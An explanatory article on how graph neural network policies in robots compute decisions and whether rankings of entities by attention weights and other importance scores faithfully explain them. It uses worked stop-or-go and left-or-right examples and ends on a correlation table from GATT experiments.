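# Explaining a robot's graph neural network decision by ranking entities, and testing whether the ranking is faithful

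## What a graph neural network computes and what a faithful explanation of it is

When a robot stops in a corridor, its software can generate an explanation such as "it stopped because of the pedestrian on the left". Some robots derive such explanations from a graph in which each nearby person or object is a node. A graph neural network (GNN) computes the robot's decision from this graph. A second procedure then scores every node, ranks the nodes by score and describes the top-ranked ones in words.

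The sentence claims that a pedestrian was on the left of the corridor and that stopping for them was reasonable. It also claims that the numbers describing this pedestrian contributed to the network's output "stop", and contributed more than the numbers describing anything else. Someone standing in the corridor can check only the first claim. Suppose that a parked cart tipped the network towards stopping and the pedestrian's numbers made almost no difference. Bystanders would still accept the sentence, but an engineer who accepted it might spend a week on the pedestrian detector without fixing the real fault. What would make the second claim true depends on what the network computes.

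### The entity graph

An entity graph is a graph whose nodes are the things a robot represents (itself, people, objects, goals) and whose edges are relations between them. Each node has a feature vector, a short list of numbers about that entity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation*, built such a graph for a robot that crosses a crowd. With N people present, the graph has N + 1 nodes. A person's features are position, velocity and a radius that stands for size; the robot's also include its goal and preferred speed. The two lists differ in length, so two small networks first convert them into vectors of equal length. The edges are directed, and the edge from agent i to agent j has a number for how much j matters to i. The network computes these numbers from the node vectors at every time step.

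In *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) represent a robot arm's task as a graph of objects and target positions, or goals, with every node connected to every other. In their block-moving tasks, each node has five features: its kind (a block, a box cover, a goal for a block or a goal for a cover), three coordinates, and a yes-or-no entry for whether the goal is full or the object is already in one. The network outputs a probability for each object and each goal, and the arm moves the most probable object to the most probable goal. A network used this way is a policy, a function from what the robot represents to what it does.

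The choice of input features limits which explanations can be true. The network of Chen and colleagues receives no information about where people are looking, so "It stopped because the pedestrian was staring at a phone" could be a false explanation even if the pedestrian was doing so. At most, phone use might affect the network's decision through the pedestrian's speed, and then speed would be the better explanation.

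Roboticists use graphs largely because the number of entities changes from scene to scene. Lin and colleagues point out that an ordinary feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, so one that has learned to handle three blocks cannot take a fourth. Their GNN learned from demonstrations with three and four blocks and scored between 0.85 and 1.0 on stacks of nine, depending on the variant. *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the same reason for using a graph in crowds, where the number of neighbours keeps changing. A graph also doesn't require its nodes to be in any order, which suits crowds because pedestrians have no natural order. Bahi's survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), attributes both advantages to the design of the network, which combines a node's neighbours with an operation that ignores their order and applies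 the same update at every node.

### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and computes a new vector for itself from the total and its own old vector. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, put this into a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. Their subject was the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, but nothing in the formula depends on chemistry. For a node i with neighbours j,

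mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the current vector of node i, eᵢⱼ describes the edge between i and j, the function M forms a message, and the function U updates the node. Training sets the parameters of both functions. After the last layer, a readout function turns the node vectors into the output.

One of the simplest versions, which Lin and colleagues tried on their arm, uses the neighbour's vector itself as the message and averages instead of adding:

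hᵢ′ = σ(θ₁hᵢ + θ₂ · average of hⱼ over the neighbours)

All nodes share the learned parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

How a layer combines messages affects which explanations of its output can be true. Bahi notes that an average loses the number of neighbours and a maximum loses all but the dominant one. For example, a one-layer policy that averages messages and has no separate count of people gives the same output for three pedestrians with identical features as for one. It would therefore be false to say that this policy stopped the robot because there were so many people.

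With one layer, information reaches a node only from its direct neighbours. With two layers it also arrives from the neighbours' neighbours, because the neighbours' vectors took it in during the first layer. In general, L layers let information travel L steps along the edges. In the crowd graph of Chen and colleagues the robot has a direct edge to everybody, so further layers bring in no further people. They bring in relations between people. Suppose that one person is walking straight at another, who is about to step aside into the robot's path. After the first layer, the second person's vector contains information about the first. After the second layer, the robot's vector contains it too. The update that does this is

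H′ = σ(AHW) + H

where H has one row per agent, A holds the pairwise weights, W is a learned matrix, and the added H carries every agent's previous vector forward. A separate network then reads the robot's row and estimates how good the situation is. The robot compares such estimates when it chooses among 80 combinations of speed and heading.

Stacking layers makes it harder to attribute a decision to a single entity. By the second layer, the message from the person who is about to step aside also carries information about the person walking toward them, so a score for that message reflects both people. A procedure that ranks the messages in the last layer could therefore disagree with one that ranks the entities at the input, even if both rankings are calculated correctly.

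A node's computation graph consists of the nodes and edges from which information can reach it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) observe in *GNNExplainer* that this graph determines everything the network uses to produce the output at that node. This gives one firm rule, that an explanation is false if it names a pedestrian outside the computation graph of the robot's node. The rule excludes nobody if every node connects to every other, as in the graph of Lin and colleagues. But if edges join only entities that are close together, a pedestrian five links from the robot cannot affect the robot's output in a three-layer network.

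Most successful GNNs have only two to four layers, according to Bahi, because deeper networks run into two problems. Repeated averaging pulls all node vectors towards a common value (over-smoothing), and information from a rapidly growing number of distant nodes has to fit into one vector of fixed size (over-squashing). Because of over-squashing, an entity can be inside the computation graph and still barely affect the output.

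### Attention layers

A plain sum or average treats all neighbours alike once their messages have formed. An attention layer learns how much each neighbour should count. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. For each neighbour j of node i, a small learned function a computes a raw score sᵢⱼ = a(Whᵢ, Whⱼ), where W is a learned matrix. A softmax turns the raw scores into shares, and the node takes the weighted sum of the messages Whⱼ:

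αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ)

The share αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Attention weights are positive and sum to one over a node's neighbours, so each weight measures a neighbour's importance relative to the others. If the robot's only neighbour in the graph is a pedestrian at the far end of an otherwise empty hall, that pedestrian gets a weight of 1 whether or not the robot has any reason to slow down.

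In the experiments of Veličković and colleagues, a node counts among its own neighbours, so part of its attention goes to itself. They also found it helpful to run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, which gives each edge several weights. The matrix A in the crowd network also comes from a softmax, taken over pairwise similarities between the agents' vectors.

Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights explain a network's output at all. Veličković and colleagues describe the raw scores as indicating the "importance" of one node's features to another, and suggest that studying the weights may help with interpretability. Bahi calls the weights a first but unreliable means of interpretation.

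### Faithfulness and plausibility

An importance score is any number used to represent the role a node or edge played in an output, and an attention weight is one of many candidates. An explainer is a procedure that produces importance scores for a trained model. For example, GNNExplainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and returns a small part of the graph and a few node features. Lin and colleagues adapted it to their robot arm and obtained explanations stating that the policy chose a given block because of its relation to certain other nodes, and that the block's height was the most important feature.

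Such a statement can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. The standard account of the difference comes from a paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Its example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar text for each new decision. The text reads well, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model's calculation.

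A screen that highlights the nearest pedestrian every time the robot stops would convince most people most of the time, even though its software uses no information from the policy. A faithful explanation can also seem wrong. If the policy stops the robot because the detector has classified a reflection in a glass door as a cart, a faithful explanation names a cart that is not there, and a visitor will conclude that the explainer is broken.

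Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge acts on it. The same applies to an accident investigator reading a robot's log.

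An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful, so testing whether it helps them doesn't test its faithfulness. A thought experiment in the same paper illustrates this. An explainer highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their performance improves, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a display could help a supervisor of ten robots notice likely errors even if every sentence on it about pedestrians were false.

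Human agreement with a ranking is no better evidence that the ranking is faithful. In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks*, the robot's graph policy uses attention weights that a network learned from human gaze. A ranking by these weights should therefore seem plausible to people, but the policy's choice of action may not have depended most on the highest-weighted person.

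### Why there is usually no answer key

A list of the entities that the network relied on would make faithfulness simple to test, but people cannot write one. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. An annotator can mark the entity that a careful driver would have stopped for, but this is a judgement about what the network should have used. It fails as a test of faithfulness when the robot has stopped for a bad reason, which is when an explanation is most needed.

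Bahi regards the lack of ground truth as the deepest difficulty in explaining GNNs, since the correct explanation is rarely known outside synthetic settings. In a synthetic graph, the designer decides which pattern determines the right answer. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer this way, by planting small motifs in artificial graphs. Even then, a trained network may have found a way to reach the right answers without relying on the planted pattern.

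An engineer can print every weight, message and vector that led to a stop, but the printout gives no rule for dividing one output among several entities whose messages the network has mixed. There may be no correct division. Jacovi and Goldberg note, without endorsing the assumption, that many evaluation methods assume the parts of an input contribute independently. A ranking with one number per entity also relies on this assumption. If two pedestrians stand on opposite sides of a corridor, and the robot could pass either one alone but cannot pass between them, neither is "the" reason for stopping. Ying and colleagues describe the same problem for edges. In some tasks an edge matters only if a second path exists that closes a cycle, and separate scores for the edge and the path cannot add up to their joint effect.

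Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by checking whether the top-ranked entities were necessary or sufficient for the decision. These tests seldom justify a yes-or-no verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This standard seems right for robots, because an explainer that works well in quiet corridors but badly in dense crowds is still useful to someone who knows this limit.

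### The stop-or-go example

The stop-or-go example illustrates these questions with a made-up network small enough to check by hand. Nobody trained this network, and no robot runs it. The robot's node receives messages from three entities (pedestrian A, pedestrian B and cart C) through a single attention layer with one head, and it does not attend to itself. Each message is one number, positive if it favours stopping and negative if it favours driving on.

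| Entity | Unnormalised attention | Attention weight | Message towards "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian B | 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Cart C | 1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The unnormalised attention is exp(s), the numerator of the softmax. The three values add up to 10, so dividing each by 10 gives the weights. The weighted sum of the messages is

(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 2.0) + (0.1 × −1.0) = 0.56

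The network then adds a bias of −0.3, which is the same in every scene and shifts the decision towards driving on. The final score is 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26. A score above zero means "stop". The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), converts 0.26 into a probability of stopping of 0.565, so the decision is fairly close.

When the robot stops, every number in the calculation for that decision is known, but its software still has to identify who caused it to stop.

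## Choosing the decision and the entities to explain

In the stop-or-go example, the network outputs a single score, and its sign decides whether the robot stops. Most robot policies don't have such a simple output. Before computing importance scores, an engineer has to choose which output to explain, which alternative to compare it with, and whether to score nodes, edges or something else. Mistakes in these choices are hard to spot because an explainer applied to the wrong output can still explain that output correctly.

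### The output

The block-moving policy of Lin and colleagues uses one softmax to turn its raw scores for the objects into probabilities and a separate one for the goals. The choice of block and the choice of goal are therefore separate decisions to explain, although the arm carries out both in a single movement. The version that loads a dishwasher has two further outputs, one for the orientation of the dish and one for opening or closing a rack. Since the probabilities in a softmax sum to one, a block's probability can rise just because another block's raw score has fallen, so the explanation for picking one block may involve another that the arm didn't move.

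In many crowd-navigation systems the network outputs no action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks with Attention Learned from Human Gaze*, trained a network F to estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward the robot can expect from then on. At each step the software goes through the candidate actions. For each action a it predicts the next state ŝₐ of the robot and the crowd, runs F on that imagined state, and then picks

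a* = argmaxₐ [ R(s, a) + γF(ŝₐ) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in the current state s, and γ is a discount factor between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less.

Each forward pass through F evaluates one imagined state. The attention weights in that pass describe how the network mixed the entities' vectors while estimating how good that state would be. They do not compare actions, because each action is evaluated in a separate pass with its own weights. The earlier crowd network of Chen, Hu and colleagues has 80 candidate actions, so one decision involves 80 sets of weights. The immediate reward R also affects the choice without passing through the network. Weights from running F on the present scene are even less connected to the decision, because the decision rule never uses F(s).

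Other policies output a continuous action. In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained a network that outputs a velocity of up to 1 m/s in any direction. Because "stop" is not a separate action, the engineer has to decide what speed counts as stopping, and whether to explain the speed or the direction. Suppose the robot is driving straight ahead at 0.6 m/s. Without a certain cart it would drive straight ahead at 1.0 m/s, and without a certain pedestrian it would keep its speed but turn 37 degrees to the left. Removing the cart changes the velocity vector by 0.40 m/s and removing the pedestrian changes it by 0.38 m/s, so a score based on the total change ranks them about equally, even though the cart affects only the speed and the pedestrian only the direction. Liu and colleagues' network also computes a value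 estimate from the same final vector as the velocity. The same attention weights contribute to both outputs, so they don't distinguish an entity's influence on the velocity from its influence on the estimate.

A network can also output an embedding, a vector that is useful only in comparison with other vectors. Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, studied a network that helps a robot work out where it is in an office. The network turns the objects around a place into a vector of 32 numbers, and the software looks for the place on a map with the nearest vector. They explained the similarity between two places' vectors, which is a single number, so each explanation concerns a pair of places. A couch might raise the similarity to the correct place but raise the similarity to a wrong place even more, so a high score for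 the couch would not show that it helped the robot find its position.

### The contrast

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two people, A and B, are nearby. The values below are invented, and this scene is separate from the stop-or-go example.

| People in the graph | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.8 | Left |
| B only | 1.5 | 1.3 | Left |
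| A only | 1.0 | 1.1 | Right |

Suppose a robot goes left because the value of going left is 0.2 higher than the value of going right. Person A lowers both values by 0.5, perhaps by standing where the robot must slow down whichever way it goes, so left leads by 0.2 with or without A. Person B lowers only the value of going right, by 0.3, and without B the robot would go right. If the score is the change in the value of the chosen action, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. If the score is the change in left's lead over right, A gets 0 and B gets 0.3. Both rankings are correct, but only the ranking by lead explains why the robot went left. B affects only the forward pass for going right, so an engineer who inspected only the pass for going left could not find B's influence.

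A contrastive explanation, according to the review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), explains why an agent chose one behaviour over another. There is a published counterpart of the left-or-right example in chess. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, examined a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap. But taking it off the board changes the values of all moves by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods marked it as important. Puri and colleagues instead convert the moves' values Q into shares with a softmax, and measure how much the chosen move's share falls when a piece disappears:

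P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen move, s is the position, and s′ is the position without the piece. A softmax depends only on the differences between values, so changing all of them equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the left-or-right example, Δp is 0 for A and 0.550 − 0.475 = 0.075 for B.

The full score combines Δp with a relevance term that shrinks when removing a piece changes the relative shares of the moves Stockfish did not choose. The term is meant to discount pieces that matter only to other moves, such as a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move better. This seems wrong for a contrastive question. Person B is like that pawn, because removing B makes going right better and doesn't change the value of going left. With only two actions, the relevance term has no effect. If the robot could also wait,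 the term would lower B's score, even though B is the entire reason for going left rather than right.

Forty chess players averaged 72% accuracy on puzzles with these highlights and 57% without any. Highlights from two older methods lowered accuracy to 41% and 25%. This is good evidence that the new highlights help players, but it doesn't test whether the highlights reflect Stockfish's calculation. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) is based on a similar observation, that a state contains features favouring the rejected actions as well as the chosen one, and describes a way to train a highlighter on the contrast between them.

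Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, can explain several quantities that are easy to confuse. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) distinguishes a feature's contribution to the agent's performance from its contribution to the probability of an action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) adds that explaining a value function explains only the estimate of future reward, not the agent's behaviour or the reward it can actually expect. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains behaviour by taking the difference between an action's probability when every feature is known and when none is, and dividing it among the features. A single pedestrian can contribute differently to each of these quantities. For example, if the crowd network underestimates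 future reward when people are standing still, a stationary pedestrian could greatly lower its estimate without changing the robot's route or how well the trip goes.

The alternative must also be something the network could have output. The stop-or-go score already compares stopping with driving on. The question "Why did it stop rather than slow down?" cannot be answered for that network, because slowing down is not one of its outputs.

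### Nodes, edges, features and classes

People usually want to know which entity mattered, but several explainers score edges. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, explain the behaviour of simulated robot teams by scoring the communication links between robots. An engineer who wants a ranking of robots has to combine these scores, and the obvious way is to add up the edges that carry a node's messages:

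score(j) = Σᵢ mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the score of the edge that carries j's message to i.

Summing an entity's edge scores can change the ranking. Suppose person A's edge to the robot scores 0.6 and A's other edges score 0. Person B's edge to the robot scores 0.3, and B's edges to two other people score 0.2 each. The totals rank B first, by 0.7 to 0.6. In a one-layer policy this ranking is wrong, because messages between people cannot reach the robot's output. With two layers they can, so the ranking might be right.

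Adding up edge scores for each entity also hides the relations between entities. In the explanations that Lin and colleagues obtained, the important edges always started or ended at the selected object. Adding each edge's score to the entities at both ends would therefore tend to rank that object first, so the explanation for picking a block would be the block itself. Liu and colleagues give an example from crowds, in which person A forces person B to turn into the robot's path. The robot reacts because of what happened between A and B, which separate totals for A and B don't show. Their network also uses one attention calculation for pairs of people and another for the robot and each person. Each calculation has its own softmax, so adding weights from both means adding fractions of different totals.

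Some networks contain no relations between people. Chen, Liu and colleagues fix the weight between any two different people at zero, so a faithful edge-based explanation of their robot's decision cannot link one person to another.

If an engineer needs to know whether a pedestrian's position or speed mattered, a node may be too coarse a unit, and the explainer then has to score features. For other purposes, the unit should be a group of nodes. Bissessur and colleagues remove every object of one class from the office graph, for example all 35 computers, and divide the change in performance by the frequency of the class. This measures how useful computers are for localisation across the office, but it cannot identify the object that let the robot work out which corner it was in.

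### The robot's own node and missing entities

Kailas and colleagues count each robot among its own neighbours, and the gaze-trained network of Chen, Liu and colleagues also has a weight for the robot's own vector. Leaving the robot out can make the ranking misleading. Suppose the robot's own weight is 0.90, entity A's is 0.06 and entity B's is 0.04. A display that drops the robot and rescales the other weights gives A 60% of the importance, although the robot may have slowed down mainly because it was close to its goal.

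Including the robot's node doesn't fully solve this. Chen, Liu and colleagues add the robot's state, including its distance from the goal, to the input of every node and feed it to the value network again after the graph layers. The robot's state can therefore affect the estimate without crossing any edge. Deleting a person's node also deletes a copy of the robot's state, so the change in value isn't due only to removing that person.

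An explainer can rank only the entities that the robot's perception system has put in the graph. In Liu and colleagues' graph, people outside the robot's field of view have no node. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, blocks inside a closed box have no node until the arm opens the box. If a robot drives towards a child its camera has missed, a faithful ranking for "drive on" will list only other entities. The engineer needs to know that the child was not in the graph, so it makes sense to compare the list of nodes with the scene before looking at any scores.

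An entity can also be in the graph with a wrong feature. When Lin and colleagues had a real arm pack blocks into a bucket, the bucket hid the goals, so the detector misidentified which ones were full, and the policy kept choosing the lowest goal. A faithful explanation of that choice might well include the false claim that the goal was empty, as with the reflection that was detected as a cart.

### One time step or a whole episode

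Kailas and colleagues measure the quality of explanations at each time step and then average over steps and episodes. This is reasonable for comparing explainers, but averaging the importance scores themselves would be a poor way to explain a single stop, because if a robot stands still for 2 steps out of 100, the average mostly reflects the steps when it was driving.

A single step can also be too short. The network of Liu and colleagues passes a memory vector from each step to the next, so a person who has just left the field of view can still affect the robot's velocity without having a node to rank. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* more broadly criticizes saliency maps, which score the parts of an input, for covering only the current state and ignoring other possible causes, such as the agent's plan, its current goal or outside events. The policy of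 Lin and colleagues has no memory, so one step contains everything its network used.

### What experts want explained

For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) asked experts what they would want to know about plans for many robots moving at once. They interviewed four people with experience in areas such as warehouses, mining and computer games, and ten experts then filled in a questionnaire. No lay users took part, and the study covered path planners in general rather than GNN policies, so it is only indirect evidence about what a bystander would ask a robot in a corridor.

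The experts produced more than twenty kinds of why-question. Several were contrastive, such as why some agents took one path when the user had expected another. Others were why an agent waited so long, or why it always got precedence across many different problems. To prompt discussion, Brandao and colleagues built a simple explainer that forces the agent onto the expected path, solves the planning problem again and compares the costs. If the costs are equal, the planner chose its path by chance, and ranking the nearby robots would give a false reason for that choice. The experts also listed many reasons that are not entities, including the cost function, the planner's settings and software bugs.

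Several participants objected that the sample explanations covered only one agent or a pair. They wanted to see the "critical agents" and everyone affected by them. Kailas and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to score the links in a team. Participants also wanted explanations to trace chains of events back to a core event. Suppose that robot 1 breaks down, robot 2 stops behind it, and robot 3 stops behind robot 2. A faithful ranking for robot 3 at that moment could put robot 2 first, even though the engineer needs to repair robot 1.

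## Scoring entities by attention weights

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any importance score, because the network has already computed them. In a policy with attention layers, each neighbour of the robot's node has an attention weight, so an engineer can sort the entities by weight and report the top one. A network with one attention layer and one head gives a single list. Larger networks give several, and the engineer can either use only the last layer, because its messages go directly into the robot's final vector, or average each edge's weight over all layers and heads. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that research on explaining GNNs has mostly used the average, usually as a baseline for another explainer.

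Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, read attention this way for a robot crossing a crowd. (They are not the Chen and Liu who trained a network on human gaze.) Their network, SARL, combines the robot's state and person i's state into a vector eᵢ. One small network turns eᵢ into a message hᵢ. Another turns eᵢ, together with the average of everybody's vectors, into a raw attention score. A softmax converts the scores into weights αᵢ, and the crowd as a whole becomes

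c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

A final network estimates the value of the situation from c and the robot's state. A second version, LM-SARL, also puts a small map of the people around person i into eᵢ.

Chen and colleagues reported LM-SARL's attention scores for one dense scene with five people. The person farthest from the robot scored lowest, and a nearby person who was walking away also scored low. The closest person scored high, but the highest score went to someone slightly farther away who was likely to come closest in the next few steps. Chen and colleagues concluded that the network reasons well about people's relative importance. The scores look sensible, but the paper doesn't report how the robot's choice changes when one of the five people is removed.

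Attention weights are popular as explanations for two reasons. They require almost no extra computation, since they need no second network or repeated runs. They are also part of the calculation that produces the output, because each weight multiplies a message. The second reason is a good one, but it applies equally to every other number in that calculation, including the message.

### The message behind the weight

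In the stop-or-go example, sorting by attention puts pedestrian A first. Multiplying each weight by its message gives a different order.

| Entity | Attention weight | Message | Weight × message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Cart C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The products add up to 0.56, and the bias lowers the final score to 0.26. Pedestrian B contributes more than 0.26 by itself, while pedestrian A contributes less than a quarter of that. Pedestrian A has the largest attention weight, but it would be false to say that the robot stopped because of A.

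A second problem is that attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show whether an entity pushed towards the decision or against it. The cart's message favours driving on, but its weight does not show that.

SARL could fail in the same way because separate networks compute its weights and its messages, so a person could have a large αᵢ and a message hᵢ close to zero. A person's message can also contain information about somebody else. In the dense scene, SARL without the maps slowed down and waited, while LM-SARL's policy favored turning and passing behind two of the people. Chen and colleagues credit this to the maps' information about interactions between people. Each person's vector already includes that information when the network computes the weights, so five attention scores cannot show which interaction led to the turn.

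Ranking entities by weight times message improves on ranking by weight alone, and in the stop-or-go example it divides the sum exactly among the entities. In a real network, though, messages are vectors, and later layers process their sum. An engineer could rank entities by the length of the weighted vector, but a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers' output. The ranking also needs a measure of how the output responds to each message.

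### One ranking for every node

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) proves that the original graph attention network of Veličković and colleagues is limited, within one head of one layer, to ranking neighbours in the same order for every node.

The proof takes a few lines. The network, usually called GAT, computes the raw score that node i gives to neighbour j as

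sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

The symbol ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and a is a learned vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor such as 0.2. The first half of a, called a₁, only ever multiplies Whᵢ, and the second half, a₂, only multiplies Whⱼ. The score is therefore

sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀWhᵢ + a₂ᵀWhⱼ)

The first term is the same for all of node i's neighbours, so it doesn't affect their order. LeakyReLU and the softmax don't change the order either, because both preserve which of two numbers is larger. The order therefore depends only on a₂ᵀWhⱼ, which doesn't involve node i. Node i's features can affect how evenly the weights are spread, but not which neighbours rank higher.

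Suppose two robots share a graph and both have pedestrians A and B as neighbours, with A in front of the first robot and behind the second. If a GAT head gives A more weight than B for the first robot, it does so for the second as well. Each robot's calculation uses these weights, but it would be wrong to read the second robot's ranking as showing which pedestrian matters more to that robot. With several heads, the theorem holds for each head separately. The ranking by average weight can still differ between nodes, because a node can sharpen one head's weights and flatten another's.

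The limitation also affects a single robot. Let g be +1 if the robot's goal is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and define p the same way for a pedestrian. With one pedestrian on each side, the robot should give more weight to the one on the side of its goal. A GAT score is LeakyReLU(c₁g + c₂p), where c₁ and c₂ are learned numbers. The pedestrian on the right gets the larger weight if c₂ is positive, and the one on the left does if c₂ is negative, regardless of where the goal is.

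Brody and colleagues repair this by changing the order of operations. Their version, GATv2, applies the learned vector a after the nonlinearity:

sᵢⱼ = aᵀLeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

The two nodes' features now mix before LeakyReLU, so the effect of a neighbour's features can depend on node i. For example, GATv2 can learn the score LeakyReLU(g + p) + LeakyReLU(−g − p). If the goal is on the right, the pedestrian on the right scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the one on the left scores 0, which gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17. The weights swap if the goal is on the left.

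To test this, Brody and colleagues built a lookup task. Each graph has k "key" nodes, which hold a letter and a number, and k "query" nodes, which hold only a letter. The network has to predict each query's number by finding the key with the same letter. GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. In a test with ten queries, all ten gave most weight to the same key. GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head scored 100% on both training data and new graphs, even with 100 keys.

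These experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show that GATv2's weights explain its outputs any better. But they give engineers a reason to check which formula a policy uses, since Brody and colleagues found in 2021 that the original formula was standard in all popular GNN libraries. The theorem doesn't apply to some robot policies. SARL computes its scores with its own small network and feeds the robot's state into every person's vector. The crowd network of Liu and colleagues multiplies a vector for the robot with a vector for each person (scaled dot-product attention), so a change in the robot's state can change how the people are ranked.

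### Following the paths between layers

In a network with several layers, averaging the weights across layers does not account for the route by which information reaches the robot. For example, in a two-layer policy, pedestrian D might have an edge to pedestrian B but none to the robot. If the D-to-B edge has weight 0.8 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second, and the B-to-robot edge has weight 0.3 in both, the averages are 0.85 and 0.30. The edge between the two pedestrians then seems far more important than the edge from B to the robot.

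But the 0.9 has no effect on the robot. It controls how much D contributes to B's vector in the second layer, and B sends no messages to the robot's node after that layer. The 0.8 does affect the robot, but anything that travels along the edge from D to B then passes along B's edge to the robot, which multiplies it by 0.3.

GATT, the method of Shin and colleagues, corrects for both. It follows every path along which an edge's message can reach the node whose output needs explaining, multiplies the weight on that edge by all the later weights on the path, and adds up the results. Let A(m) be the matrix of attention weights in layer m, so that [A(m)]ⱼᵢ is the weight node j gives to node i's message. In a network with L layers, the score of the edge from i to j for the output at node v is

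φ = Σₘ [A(L)A(L−1)···A(m+1)]ᵥⱼ · [A(m)]ⱼᵢ

where m runs from 1 to L. The product in the first bracket covers every route from j to v in the remaining layers. For the last layer no layers remain, so the bracket equals 1 if j is v itself and 0 otherwise.

Shin and colleagues work through a two-layer network and the edge from node 40 to node 27, where node 27's output is the one to explain. In the second layer this edge has a weight of 0.25 and leads directly to the output. In the first layer its weight is 0.9, but the information then has to stay at node 27 through the second layer, where node 27 gives its own vector a weight of 0.25. The score is

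0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

A plain average would give 0.575. In the example with pedestrian D, GATT gives D's edge 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the robot's node gives itself a weight of 0.2 in the second layer, B's edge scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which reverses the order of the two edges.

Paths through other people matter for real crowd policies. Liu and colleagues tested a simulated robot whose network begins with an attention stage for pairs of people. The robot reached its goal in 89% of test cases with varied pedestrians, and in 77% when they replaced that stage with ordinary layers. A ranking that uses only the weights between the robot and each person would leave out this stage, which evidently improves the policy.

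GATT needs no training and is fast. On one synthetic graph, Shin and colleagues scored the edges for 400 nodes in 0.48 seconds, while GNNExplainer took 250 seconds. However, GATT's formula includes only attention weights, not messages. In a one-layer network, GATT equals the attention weight, so it still ranks pedestrian A first in the stop-or-go example.

### How well the repaired scores predict the output

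To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues compared GATT scores with changes in the network's output. One of their datasets was Cora, a graph of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, in which a GNN sorts the papers into seven classes. For each of 100 randomly chosen papers, they weakened every edge that could affect the result, one at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They correlated these falls with the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and random scores gave roughly 0.

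| Type of attention (two layers, Cora) | GATT | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| SuperGAT, mixed | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| SuperGAT, scaled dot product | 0.17 | 0.03 |

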